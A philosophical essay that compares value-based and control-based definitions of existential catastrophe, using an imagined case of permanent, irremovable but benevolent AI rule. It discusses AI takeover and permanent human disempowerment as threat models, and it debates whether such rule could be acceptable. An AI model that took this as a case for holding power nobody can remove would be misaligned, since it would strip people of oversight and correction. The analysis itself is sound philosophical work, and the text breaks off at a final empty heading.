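# Testing definitions of existential catastrophe: benevolent AI rule, reflective equilibrium and practical purpose

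## Two kinds of definition and the case that divides them

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction is the standard example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the related term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), and philosophers, AI researchers and charitable funders now use both terms for the dangers they consider most serious. Some writers define the catastrophe by how much value the future loses, others by whether humans keep control of their future. The difference rarely shows, because most of the disasters people worry about would meet both definitions.

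The two kinds of definition disagree about an imagined case called benevolent AI rule. AI systems gain the final say over civilization's laws, armies, economy and expansion into space, and nobody can ever remove them. They turn out to rule well. People live long lives, free in daily matters and satisfying by their own standards, and so do their descendants for as long as the universe allows. This is an existential catastrophe if the term is defined by control, but not if it is defined by value.

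### Why extinction is too narrow

The concern with extinction rests on how much time humanity could have left. In 1984, Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only killing everyone wastes all of that time. Most people think the first difference is larger. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) estimates that if a billion people can live sustainably on Earth for a billion years, and a life lasts about a century, the future holds some 10<sup>16</sup> lives, so the deaths in the war itself would be a small part of the loss.

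But if most of the loss lies in the future, humanity can suffer it without dying out. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe was the eruption rather than the takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this is a mistake, because the regime had done the worst of the damage long before the eruption. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds cases that don't involve a totalitarian regime. A war or pandemic might leave a small population that lives at subsistence level and never regains advanced technology, or extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

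Extinction is also too broad. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe runs down, so the worry must be premature extinction. *Homo sapiens* might also disappear by evolving into another species, or give way to successors just as intelligent and capable of feeling. Greaves holds that neither change would necessarily be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Extinction and existential catastrophe therefore overlap but are not the same, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people who mean extinction to say "extinction", which everybody understands.

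An existential catastrophe is an event, and an existential risk is the chance of that event happening. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* documents writers confusing the two, for instance by speaking of a pandemic "causing an existential risk".

### Bostrom's and Ord's wordings

Bostrom's 2002 definition comes from a grid that classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Having a car stolen, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are the global, terminal ones, where things going badly would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or else "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom also calls a risk terminal if it leaves people alive but permanently and radically reduces their potential to live the sort of life they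 aspire to, as with a lifetime prison sentence or permanent enslavement. These examples seem to involve a loss of control at least as much as a loss of welfare.

The same paper sorts existential risks into four groups. In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a *crunch*, human life goes on but never develops into what Bostrom calls posthumanity. In a *shriek*, it does develop, but only into a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilization gradually loses the things we value. A badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind is a bang, while one that takes over and pursues faulty goals is a shriek. Bostrom also imagines a small group choosing the goals of the first superintelligence, and so the character of the whole posthuman world. He writes that whether this is a shriek depends on the group's values,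 so by 2002 there was already a takeover scenario whose classification depended on how good the result was.

The 2013 definition makes the evaluation explicit. An existential risk now threatens either premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" refers to Earth-originating intelligent life. (The paper goes on to build Maxipok, a rule of thumb for setting priorities, on this concept.) New classes replace the old ones, and they turn on technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum:

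- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- *Flawed realization*: humanity reaches it in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can feasibly correct this later.
- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for good.

Bostrom grants that applying the last two classes requires a value judgement. He also warns against assuming that every existential catastrophe is bad all things considered. Premature extinction counts as one by definition, even if a particular extinction would be fairly benign under some theory of value.

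The shortest definition comes from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This can happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or an inescapable dystopia. The destruction need not be total, but it must leave very little of that potential. Ord leaves the exact threshold vague.

Under Ord's definition, whether benevolent AI rule is an existential catastrophe depends largely on what "potential" means, and Ord deliberately doesn't say exactly how the set of possible futures determines it. In a passage that Convergence Analysis reproduces, he explains that potential is about what humanity can achieve through the combined actions of every human, and that "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agent we give rise to. If potential means the good futures still open, a kind and competent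 ruler might preserve all of it. If it means what *we* can still bring about, we could lose it to that same ruler, however well things went afterwards. The second reading is complicated by the fact that the AI rulers might themselves qualify as new moral agents, and so as part of "humanity".

### Four combinations of control and value

The two readings give two kinds of definition. On a value-based definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the future's value, expected value or potential. On a control-based definition, the permanent loss of human control over civilization is an existential catastrophe regardless of what happens afterward.

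Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a clear value-based definition, under which any event that wipes out "a large fraction of expected value" is an existential catastrophe. Greaves works out several more exact variants. Control-based definitions are harder to find in such a clear form, and tend to appear in writing about AI as an item on a list of outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could cause an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and politics, and they treat the resulting permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists permanent disempowerment alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, and explains it as the permanent loss of meaningful influence and of the mechanisms for restoring it. That explanation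 doesn't depend on how well people live afterwards. Yet the same paper ties existential risk in general to the loss of humanity's potential, much as Bostrom does. Some of these authors may have an underlying value-based definition and expect a humanity without influence to fare badly.

"Control" also needs defining. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes *incapacitation*, where people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, from *disenfranchisement*, where humans lose their influence over the shape of civilization. Benevolent AI rule involves complete disenfranchisement but no incapacitation. Whether it also involves domination, which Bales defines as illegitimate power over people, is a harder question. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans could lose control through enough disruption from AI, without any AI gaining it. Under benevolent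 AI rule, AI does gain control and uses it well.

Crossing control with value gives four combinations:

| | The future is good | The future is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep control** | Humans govern themselves and flourish. *Value-based: no catastrophe. Control-based: no catastrophe.* | Humans agree to give up technological progress for good, and most of what they could have achieved never happens. *Value-based: catastrophe. Control-based: no catastrophe.* |
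| **Humans lose control** | Benevolent AI rule. *Value-based: no catastrophe. Control-based: catastrophe.* | A badly programmed superintelligence takes over and pursues faulty goals. *Value-based: catastrophe. Control-based: catastrophe.* |

The definitions agree about the flourishing self-governed world and about the superintelligence with faulty goals. They disagree about the other two.

The ruinous future that humans choose for themselves is less far-fetched than it may sound. Ord gives the example of irrevocably giving up technological progress, which would be a catastrophe that didn't look like one, assuming our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilization. In Bostrom's purer version, a fully reliable genie offers humanity any future it wishes for, and everyone agrees on the wish. Humanity could still pick a future that looked best at the time but was dismally flawed.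 Ord calls such worlds desired dystopias and includes among them a world where we deliberately replace ourselves with machines that cannot feel. That example fits the table badly because no humans would remain to hold control.

A supporter of a control-based definition can deal with the self-chosen ruin fairly easily. Under this definition, losing control is enough for a catastrophe, but other things can be enough too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* already lists extinction and collapse as well, and one more entry could cover ruinous choices. Some such entry looks necessary anyway, because Bales counts even the whims of a single human dictator as human influence over civilization. On that understanding of control, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's totalitarian regime leaves humanity in charge. Benevolent AI rule is the sharper test because no extra entry will help. If losing control is enough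 for a catastrophe, then benevolent AI rule is one, and a supporter can withdraw that verdict only by changing the definition.

### What the case stipulates and what it leaves open

The first stipulation is that benevolent AI rule is a *lock-in*, a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Without this, the case would be less clear. When Cotton-Barratt and Ord vary their totalitarian example by giving humanity a slight chance of escape, they find that Bostrom's definition no longer gives a clear answer, because it requires a permanent loss and this loss might not be permanent. A closely related stipulation is that nobody can remove the rulers, whether by election, off switch or force. If people could dismiss the AI systems but never wanted to, a supporter of the control-based definition could reply that humans had delegated control without losing it.

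Benevolence needs careful specification, because good lives for the people in the case may not be enough. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a similar case in which the AIs care about humanity a little, enough to let it survive and live as well as its resources permit, but keep almost all of the roughly four billion reachable galaxies for themselves. An ordinary day might feel the same in both worlds. But anyone who measures the future by everything it could have contained may judge that nearly all of it has been lost. The outcome is then also a catastrophe under the value-based definition, and the two definitions no longer disagree. Some theories of value demand even more. The EA Forum's *Dystopia* entry notes that classical utilitarians might count as a dystopia a world where everyone lived forever at the level of today's most privileged citizens, because so much more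 was attainable. The case therefore has to stipulate that the AIs use all their power benevolently, including their control of the galaxies, and that little of the attainable value is wasted.

People who argue about "disempowerment" without settling this can easily misunderstand each other. *Levels of Doom* observes that some take the word to imply human extinction, while others picture a world that is a good place to live.

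Two well-known stories also fall outside the case. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), Ord cites *Brave New World* and *With Folded Hands* as examples of how a misaligned attempt at utopia can go wrong. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots built to keep people from harm forbid them nearly everything, so they are plainly not free. Huxley's *Brave New World* is harder to exclude because most of its citizens are content by their own standards, though the state conditioned them to have those standards.

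The case does not specify who set the values that the AIs serve. It could have been humanity as a whole after long deliberation, a handful of developers, or the AIs themselves, perhaps by reshaping what people want. If humans set them, one might say that human choices still steer civilization indirectly.

The case also doesn't specify whether humanity consented. The AIs may have seized power, or humanity may have voted to hand it over. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's agreement. The coach has power over the players, but it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. It is doubtful that the comparison holds for a permanent arrangement, since players can leave a team and later generations would not have had a vote. The case also leaves open whether people could leave, for example to found a self-governing settlement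 around another star.

Opinions about benevolent AI rule can shift with each of these details, and two people who disagree about it may be imagining different details. But even if they agreed on the details, the two definitions would give opposite answers wherever the loss of control was real and the future was good. Does that show a fault in either definition? And should such a definition be judged by how well it fits the verdicts people hold after reflection, on remote cases as well as realistic ones, or by how well it helps them decide which dangers to work on?

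## What each definition says about benevolent AI rule

Under a control-based definition, we can show in two short steps that benevolent AI rule is an existential catastrophe. Under a value-based definition, the argument is longer, and we can conclude that such rule is not a catastrophe only under certain assumptions about what is valuable and where the future was heading before the AI systems took over.

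### Measuring the loss against extinction

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition uses the phrase "a large fraction of expected value", and they acknowledge that it relies heavily on the last two words. By "value" they mean whatever we care about and want in the world, so people with quite different moral views can use the definition. Expected value is an average over the ways the future might go, with more likely futures counting for more. They have in mind objective probabilities rather than anyone's personal degree of confidence, though they don't explain where such probabilities come from.

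Greaves specifies what the fraction is a fraction of. She takes the value of humanity's future to be the amount that the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. An event is an existential catastrophe if it costs more than a certain share of that amount. In symbols, an event C qualifies if

E[V, p] − E[V, p<sub>C</sub>] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p<sub>X</sub>])

V is how good a future is, and E[V, p] is its expected value given probabilities p. Plain p is the probabilities before anything has happened, p<sub>C</sub> is the probabilities supposing C happens, and p<sub>X</sub> is the probabilities supposing immediate painless extinction. The left side is the expected value lost if C happens, the bracket on the right is the expected value lost if extinction happens, and α is the share of the extinction loss that counts as large. Because both sides are differences, the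 comparison doesn't depend on which future is assigned a value of zero. If an outcome is worse than extinction, its loss is more than 100% of the extinction loss.

Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. She is happy to leave the exact value vague, because the concept of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. Her preferred version also requires the loss to be permanent, which makes no difference here because benevolent AI rule is stipulated to be permanent. The benchmark assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and she grants that anyone who doubts this will need a different benchmark.

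Suppose, for illustration, that extinction has a value of 0, the expected value of the future just before the AI systems take over is 100, and benevolent AI rule yields 90. The missing 10 might be things that a self-governing humanity would have done slightly better, or the unease of living under rulers whom nobody can dismiss. The takeover loses 10% of what would be lost in extinction. This is far below either threshold, so the takeover is not an existential catastrophe under this condition.

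Greaves doesn't discuss exactly this case, but she says in a footnote that a takeover by AI systems that feel nothing need not be an existential catastrophe, even if humanity died out, provided the systems went on to create large numbers of other beings with very good lives. If that is right, and if welfare is what counts, it would be odd to object to a takeover in which humans also survive and flourish.

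### What exactly has happened

An expected value depends on how one describes the event. In the example, the event was that AI systems take permanent power *and use it well*. Suppose instead that the event is only that they take permanent power, and that at that moment they have a one in ten chance of ruling well, with the future worth nothing if they don't. The expected value then falls from 100 to 9, which counts as a catastrophe even with α at 90%.

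If the AI systems later settle on ruling well, the expected value rises from 9 to 90. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that leaves much more expected value after it than there was before an "existential eucatastrophe", and they call the chance of one "existential hope". Their example from the past is the origin of life. So a takeover that ends well can be an existential catastrophe that a eucatastrophe later makes up for.

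This story requires that the AI systems' conduct is really undecided when they take over. If they were kind from the start and people just didn't know it, the objective chance of a good future hardly fell. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which are the ones the available evidence supports. By that standard, the same takeover was a catastrophe at the time, because the evidence pointed to ruin. She also considers a definition based only on the value the event actually destroys, rather than on expected value. Under that definition, a takeover that went well was never a catastrophe, though nobody living through it could have been sure.

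All these versions classify benevolent AI rule the same way, because the scenario stipulates that the AI behaves well and rules permanently. But their classifications would differ for almost any takeover that people might actually face, because people could only hope that the AI would behave well.

We also have to choose how to work out p<sub>C</sub>. The familiar method is conditioning, which means updating on the news that the event happens. If we learned that benevolent AI rule will exist one day, we would also learn that no war or pandemic will destroy civilization first, and conditioning counts that good news in the takeover's favor. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which means working out how things would go if the event happened, while holding fixed what came before it. This method counts only what the takeover causes. If the AI systems prevent the next pandemic, that counts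 in favor of their rule, but the pandemics that people had already escaped don't.

### Why "potential" adds nothing here

Ord and Bostrom define existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential instead of expected value, which might seem to make control matter more. Greaves considers three possible meanings of "potential" and concludes that only one works.

The most literal reading of "potential" is the value of the best future that is still possible. On this reading, benevolent AI rule would preserve most of humanity's potential if the rulers could still bring about something close to the best future. But the reading fails for reasons unrelated to AI. Perhaps no event makes a future strictly impossible, since even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could reassemble humanity. More realistically, a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would destroy no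 potential, because the best future would still be possible. A definition needs probabilities to distinguish a small chance of a good future from a large one.

Potential could also mean the expected value of the future *if humanity follows the best possible course of action*. Greaves rejects this definition because it assumes humanity will do the best thing. Many of the scenarios that worry people, such as a permanent dictatorship, are so bad because we don't expect humanity to do that.

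That leaves plain expected value, so Greaves thinks it less confusing to drop "potential" from the official definition. Ord's definition is ambiguous about whether humans themselves have to achieve the good future. An expected-value definition removes this ambiguity, because who brings that future about matters only if it is part of what makes the future good.

### If self-government is part of the value

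Benevolent AI rule might well be an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count anything we care about as value, and many people care about humanity running its own affairs. Greaves writes mostly about welfare but notes that a large enough loss of some other kind of value could, in principle, also be an existential catastrophe.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that self-government is worth 60 of the original 100. Benevolent AI rule eliminates that 60 and preserves 90% of the other 40, which leaves 36. The loss is 64%, so benevolent AI rule is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

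The verdict would change if self-government were worth enough. If its share of the future's total value is *s*, and the rest keeps 90% of its value, then the loss is 0.1 + 0.9*s*. This passes 50% when *s* is above about 44%, and 90% when *s* is above about 89%. To pass the 50% threshold, self-government must be worth at least four fifths as much as everything else in the future combined, including all happiness, friendship, knowledge and art. To pass the 90% threshold, it must be worth eight times as much. These are heavy weights, though they assume that the values simply add up. If the other goods were worth less to people who had no part in governing, a smaller share would be enough.

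Both calculations start from an expected value of 100, which assumes the future was secure. Suppose instead that wars, pandemics and other dangers had already cut its expected value to 50, and that the AI systems would remove those dangers. If only welfare counts, benevolent AI rule is now a gain of 40. This is a borderline eucatastrophe, since Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition requires "much more" expected value than before, and Greaves's requires an increase at least comparable to the existing expected value.

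| Illustrative case | Expected value before | Under benevolent AI rule | Change | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only welfare counts, future secure | 100 | 90 | −10% | No |
| Self-government is worth 60%, future secure | 100 | 36 | −64% | Only if α is 50% |
| Only welfare counts, future in danger | 50 | 90 | +80% | No |
| Self-government is worth 60%, future in danger | 50 | 36 | −28% | No |

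In the last row, even someone who values self-government above everything else combined may have to say that benevolent AI rule is no catastrophe, if humanity's prospects were poor enough beforehand. This is because the definition compares the outcome with what we could expect, not with what we might have achieved. On the "best possible course" reading of potential, which Greaves rejects, the starting point could stay near 100 as long as humanity was able to avoid the dangers by acting well, and the loss would again be 64%.

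### Which kind of control humans lose

The control-based derivation uses no such thresholds or probabilities. Under it, permanent loss of human control is enough for a catastrophe, and benevolent AI rule involves that loss by stipulation.

The test is whether humans have lost the relevant kind of control. Bales mostly discusses AI systems that don't care about human flourishing, but by his definitions benevolent AI rulers would completely disenfranchise humanity without incapacitating anyone.

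Bales describes a milder case of disenfranchisement, in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. He considers humanity largely disenfranchised because it has no say in how civilization develops at the largest scale. He notes that some people would not call this disempowerment, since humanity can still create a flourishing civilization of its own. That argument is weaker for benevolent AI rule, where humans don't even govern the Earth.

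Bales doesn't settle whether his galactic case is bad, or whether "disempowerment" is the right word for it. He thinks the two questions are hard to separate, because the more undesirable the loss is, the better the word fits. He also thinks the answer might depend on when we ask. If humans already shared a society with a great many AI systems that have moral status, those systems could justly have most of the influence, but it wouldn't follow that anyone should want to create such a society.

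Domination is harder to judge, because Bales mostly stays neutral on what makes power over people illegitimate. He says one plausible factor is whether those who hold power could use it against the interests of the people under them. Benevolent AI rulers could do this, so they seem to dominate people merely by having power. It is less clear whether they also dominate people by *using* it. Bales takes one view from the philosopher Amy Allen, that exercising power over someone is domination unless it is for that person's benefit. Benevolent rulers do exercise power for people's benefit, so on this view their use of it would not be domination.

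Under a control-based definition, human disenfranchisement is enough for an existential catastrophe, largely regardless of who had control before. Bales remarks that a cruel human dictator losing control of society is different from a democracy losing it. But even a dictator's whims count as human influence. If kind AI systems permanently took power from a dictator who ruled the whole world, the last of that influence would be gone. A control-based definition makes this a catastrophe, even if everyone except the dictator welcomes it.

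### Whether the warnings about disempowerment cover good outcomes

Authors who list permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe may not have been thinking of benevolent AI rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't count dependence on AI, temporary delegation or even a finite interruption of human control as permanent disempowerment. But benevolent AI rule would stay at or near 0 forever on the paper's scale, where 1 is strong human influence and 0 is no meaningful agency.

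But the paper adds that the loss of agency must be extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's future potential. This could simply describe what a total and permanent loss of agency amounts to, or it could be a further test. If it is a further test, we have to ask whether humanity's potential has shrunk under rulers who serve it well, and the answer depends on everything discussed above.

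The argument by Kulveit et al. is similar. In their scenario, AI gradually replaces human labor and thinking, weakening people's influence without a sudden takeover. Read by itself, their conclusion that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe covers benevolent AI rule. Their worry, however, is that institutions serve human interests partly because they need human participation, and might stop doing so once they no longer need it. They also speak of an irrecoverable loss of potential alongside the disempowerment. Someone could accept their whole argument and still think that humanity would lose little if the new rulers went on serving its interests.

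*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) goes further, and calls the loss of autonomy "a harm for which no reward can adequately compensate". If so, good rule can't make up for it. But the paper defines autonomy as a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life, including what to believe and whom to love. People under benevolent AI rule are free in daily matters, so they might keep much of their personal autonomy even after collective self-government ends. The paper also compares people without autonomy to slaves, in the sense that they live under someone else's control. That comparison does apply to benevolent AI rule, and a well-developed political theory supports it.

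### The argument that a kind master is still a master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers got control, humans might never get it back, and that with luck the computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, asks what would be wrong with being the pet of a kind owner. His answer draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of republicanism, a political tradition that runs from ancient Rome through the Italian city-states to the American Revolution.

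Pettit thinks of freedom as not being dominated, whereas most people today think of it as not being interfered with. One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests and opinions of the people it affects. Because domination requires only the capacity to interfere, someone can be dominated for a whole lifetime without suffering any interference.

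The classic example is a slave whose master happens to be good-natured. Pettit's 2003 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Republicanism*, mentions the American colonists, who might pay only a penny in tax to a government that had the power to take their last penny. Even if the British were well-disposed, "the subjects of a kindly master were subjects still". The encyclopedia's later entry, also titled *Republicanism*, describes a hypothetical colony that revolts against a mild and neglectful empire, then gets its own government, which interferes more. If freedom is the absence of interference, independence has made the colonists less free, which many people find hard to believe.

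Sparrow applies this to superintelligent AI, which he argues could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. It could therefore interfere in our choices at will, and nothing outside it would force it to consider our interests. He concludes that even a friendly AI would dominate us, and we would be unfree.

Sparrow considers several ways in which AI rule might leave us free. A friendly AI might interfere only when this was good for us, but so might a benevolent dictator, and Sparrow thinks we are free under such power only if we can resist it. Or the AI might ask us what we want and act on the answer. This is better, but citizens control a government that listens to them only because they can overthrow it as a last resort, and nobody can do that under benevolent AI rule.

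Sparrow also considers an AI that is guaranteed to stay friendly because it will never want to be anything else. He concedes that this example pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but thinks we would still be unfree because the AI could harm us if it wanted to. In his view, we would be free only if the AI were unable to act against our interests. He doubts that we could build such an AI, and isn't sure that something with such limits on its desires would count as an agent. So making the benevolence permanent, as the test case does, wouldn't satisfy him.

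Benevolent AI rule might satisfy some other republicans, depending on how the AI systems govern. Republicans disagree about what makes power arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some say power isn't arbitrary as long as effective rules that everyone knows reliably control it, while others insist that the people subject to the power must control it themselves. If the AI rulers follow a public constitution, and other AI systems enforce it against them, then on the first view they may not dominate anyone. Humans would still have no influence over civilization, so a supporter of a control-based definition would still see a catastrophe. The republican argument therefore gives that definition uncertain support, because good enough institutions could end the domination without giving humans back any control.

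### The welfarist reply

Welfarists think that nothing matters in itself except how well individual lives go, so they can accept that people under benevolent AI rule are unfree and deny that this is a disaster. Domination is normally dangerous because masters turn cruel and their subjects learn to flatter and fear them. Sparrow mentions that humans might work to please the AI, dread the day their luck runs out, and find it hard to make plans. But these harms all make lives go worse, so a value-based definition already accounts for them. If the rulers never turn cruel and people's lives really are good, a welfarist has no further reason for regret.

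Republicans can't answer that free people are always happier, because they themselves distinguish freedom from happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a reform which curbs a master's authority makes the slaves freer, but not necessarily better off all things considered. Republicans therefore have to say that freedom matters even when it doesn't make people better off. They can point out that we object to slavery even when the master is gentle, and the entry quotes Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave: "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". A welfarist will probably suspect that the incidents influence that judgement more than it appears.

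Non-welfarists can also resist Sparrow's argument. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that God, as many philosophers conceive of God, would have at least as much power over us as a superintelligent AI. We couldn't overthrow God or deal with God as equals. So if we shouldn't want a friendly AI to exist because it would dominate us, we shouldn't want God to exist either, however good God is. Anyone who would welcome God's existence has to reject one of the argument's premises. Luck suggests replacing the premise that we should want to be free with the premise that we should want to be free, but not so free that nobody can dominate us for the right reasons.

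To support this, Luck describes a future in which new technology has made humanity decadent and fearful, and humanity decides to attack any alien civilization that might become a rival. In one version, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all sentient life. In a second version, the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though an AI dominates humanity in it.

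The judgment about the aliens is hard to dispute, but the example shows only that we might want someone to be able to stop us from committing an atrocity, which falls short of supporting benevolent AI rule. Luck's ideal ruler leaves people as much freedom as possible and intervenes only when intervening is right, whereas the rulers in the test case have the final say over everything, including matters where humans would have done no harm. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have even the more limited power.

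### How much self-government is worth

Sparrow and Luck agree more than their titles suggest, since both treat freedom as valuable but possible to outweigh, and neither quantifies the tradeoff. Sparrow calls the arrival of superintelligent AI "disastrous for humanity" because of what it would do to our freedom, but he allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pet, if the benefits were spectacular enough. Luck agrees that people would lose freedom, and says we have to weigh that loss against the good an intervention does.

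The value-based verdict depends on the figure. For a strict welfarist, self-government is worth nothing in itself, and benevolent AI rule is a small loss or even a gain. If no reward can compensate for the loss of autonomy, and autonomy includes collective self-government, then a value-based definition makes benevolent AI rule a catastrophe, just as a control-based one does. Most people probably hold a view between these two.

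Value-based and control-based definitions disagree about benevolent AI rule only when the person applying the value-based one thinks self-government is worth too little for its loss to be a catastrophe. The control-based definition counts benevolent AI rule as an existential catastrophe however much self-government is worth. This holds even for someone who thinks self-government makes up 5% of the future's value and who would, by their own estimate, lose less than 15% of that value.

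## What opposite verdicts show by themselves

Philosophers often reject a definition because it gets a single imagined case wrong. The best-known example concerns knowledge, which many philosophers used to define as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described two cases of justified true belief that don't seem to be knowledge. Turri's *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* gives a later case of the same kind. Mary comes home, sees a familiar figure in her husband's chair and thinks that her husband is home. The man is really her husband's brother, and she had no reason to think he was in the country. But her husband is home, dozing in another chair where she can't see him. Her belief is true and justified, yet nearly all epistemologists think she doesn't know that he is home. Textbooks treat cases like this as refuting the definition.

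### The argument from counterexample

Someone could argue in the same way against a definition of existential catastrophe:

1. A correct definition gives the correct verdict in every possible case.
2. The correct verdict on benevolent AI rule is V.
3. This definition gives the opposite verdict.
4. So this definition is incorrect.

V stands for either "it is an existential catastrophe" or "it is not one". The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

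The conflict between the two definitions shows only that one of them gives the wrong verdict on benevolent AI rule. If such rule is a catastrophe, the value-based definition is wrong, at least when combined with the view that self-government isn't worth much. If it isn't a catastrophe, the control-based definition is wrong. The conflict doesn't show which verdict is correct, and the definition that is right about this case may be wrong about others.

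Gettier's cases were persuasive because nearly every philosopher who read them agreed on the verdict, and nobody needed a rival definition to see the problem. There is much less agreement about benevolent AI rule. Sparrow thinks rule by even a friendly AI would be disastrous, while a strict welfarist would see little to regret. So anyone who uses the case against a definition has to give their own verdict on it and some reason to trust that verdict.

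Even the claim that one of the definitions must be wrong assumes that there is a correct verdict. Greaves thinks the concept of an existential catastrophe is vague, and a vague concept may have no correct verdict in some cases. If one person calls people tall from 180 cm and another from 185 cm, their opposite verdicts on someone who is 182 cm don't show that either is mistaken. The claim also assumes that both definitions are meant to define the same concept.

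### Giving each concept its own name

People who seem to disagree may just be using a word differently. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers takes an example from William James in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, keeping it between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north of it, then the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel always faces him. Once people draw this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means.

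Chalmers tests whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and asking whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. If they were arguing about what something is, he gives each proposed definition its own name. Suppose one person defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants (freedom<sub>1</sub>), and another defines it as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices (freedom<sub>2</sub>). If they still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom<sub>2</sub>, their dispute had some substance. If they agree about everything, it was probably verbal.

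We can do the same with existential catastrophe. Suppose Ann uses a value-based definition and Ben a control-based one. They stop saying "existential catastrophe" and instead say *value catastrophe* for an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's value and *control catastrophe* for one that permanently ends human control. If both think that self-government makes up 5% of the future's value, they agree that benevolent AI rule is a control catastrophe but not a value catastrophe. They agree about who rules, how people live and how much is lost. If they also agree about how hard to work to prevent it, their dispute was verbal, and neither has found a counterexample to the other's definition.

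But Ben may think that losing control is much worse in itself than Ann does. If he thinks self-government makes up 60% of the future's value, and the threshold for a value catastrophe is a 50% loss, then he will count benevolent AI rule as a value catastrophe too, and Ann won't. New names can't remove that disagreement, but it is about what is valuable, and they would still have it if Ben adopted Ann's definition.

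They may also disagree about which concept should guide action. Ben might accept Ann's 5% and still think people have a duty not to give up their descendants' right to govern themselves, however good the results. He would then give high priority to preventing control catastrophes, and she might not. This is a dispute about what people ought to do, and Chalmers thinks such disputes can be *bedrock*, meaning that nobody can restate them in more basic terms. If we also banned "ought", "right" and every other moral word, Ann and Ben would still disagree but would have no words to state their disagreement.

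The choice of definition affects where a disagreement about values shows up. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) presents an argument whose final premise is that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. The paper uses a value-based definition that loosely follows Ord's, so a reader can question this premise, as the paper acknowledges. Under a control-based definition, the premise would be true by definition. But anyone who wanted to act on the conclusion would then have to show that every existential catastrophe is terrible, and Ann would deny that benevolent AI rule is terrible. Greaves notes more generally that people with different values can agree about which events are existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad they are, or the reverse. She doesn't think either arrangement is clearly better for discussion.

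Chalmers argues that once people agree about everything else, only a question about usage remains. Ann and Ben might insist that they still disagree about which kind of event *really* is an existential catastrophe, but they could settle this by studying how researchers use the phrase. One of them might turn out to be mistaken about that usage, but they wouldn't learn anything new about AI or about which futures to avoid.

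Usage does sometimes matter. Chalmers gives the examples of laws and contracts, and of words such as "torture" and "terrorism", which can change people's attitudes to an act. He thinks astronomers who argued about whether Pluto was a planet were really arguing about what "planet" ought to mean, given the word's scientific and cultural roles. "Existential catastrophe" is similar because researchers and funders tend to give priority to dangers they describe this way. Ann and Ben therefore have a practical reason to care whose usage prevails. To decide between the two usages, they would have to compare what people would do under each, and they can't learn that from their opposite verdicts on benevolent AI rule.

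### When a good theory can overrule a case

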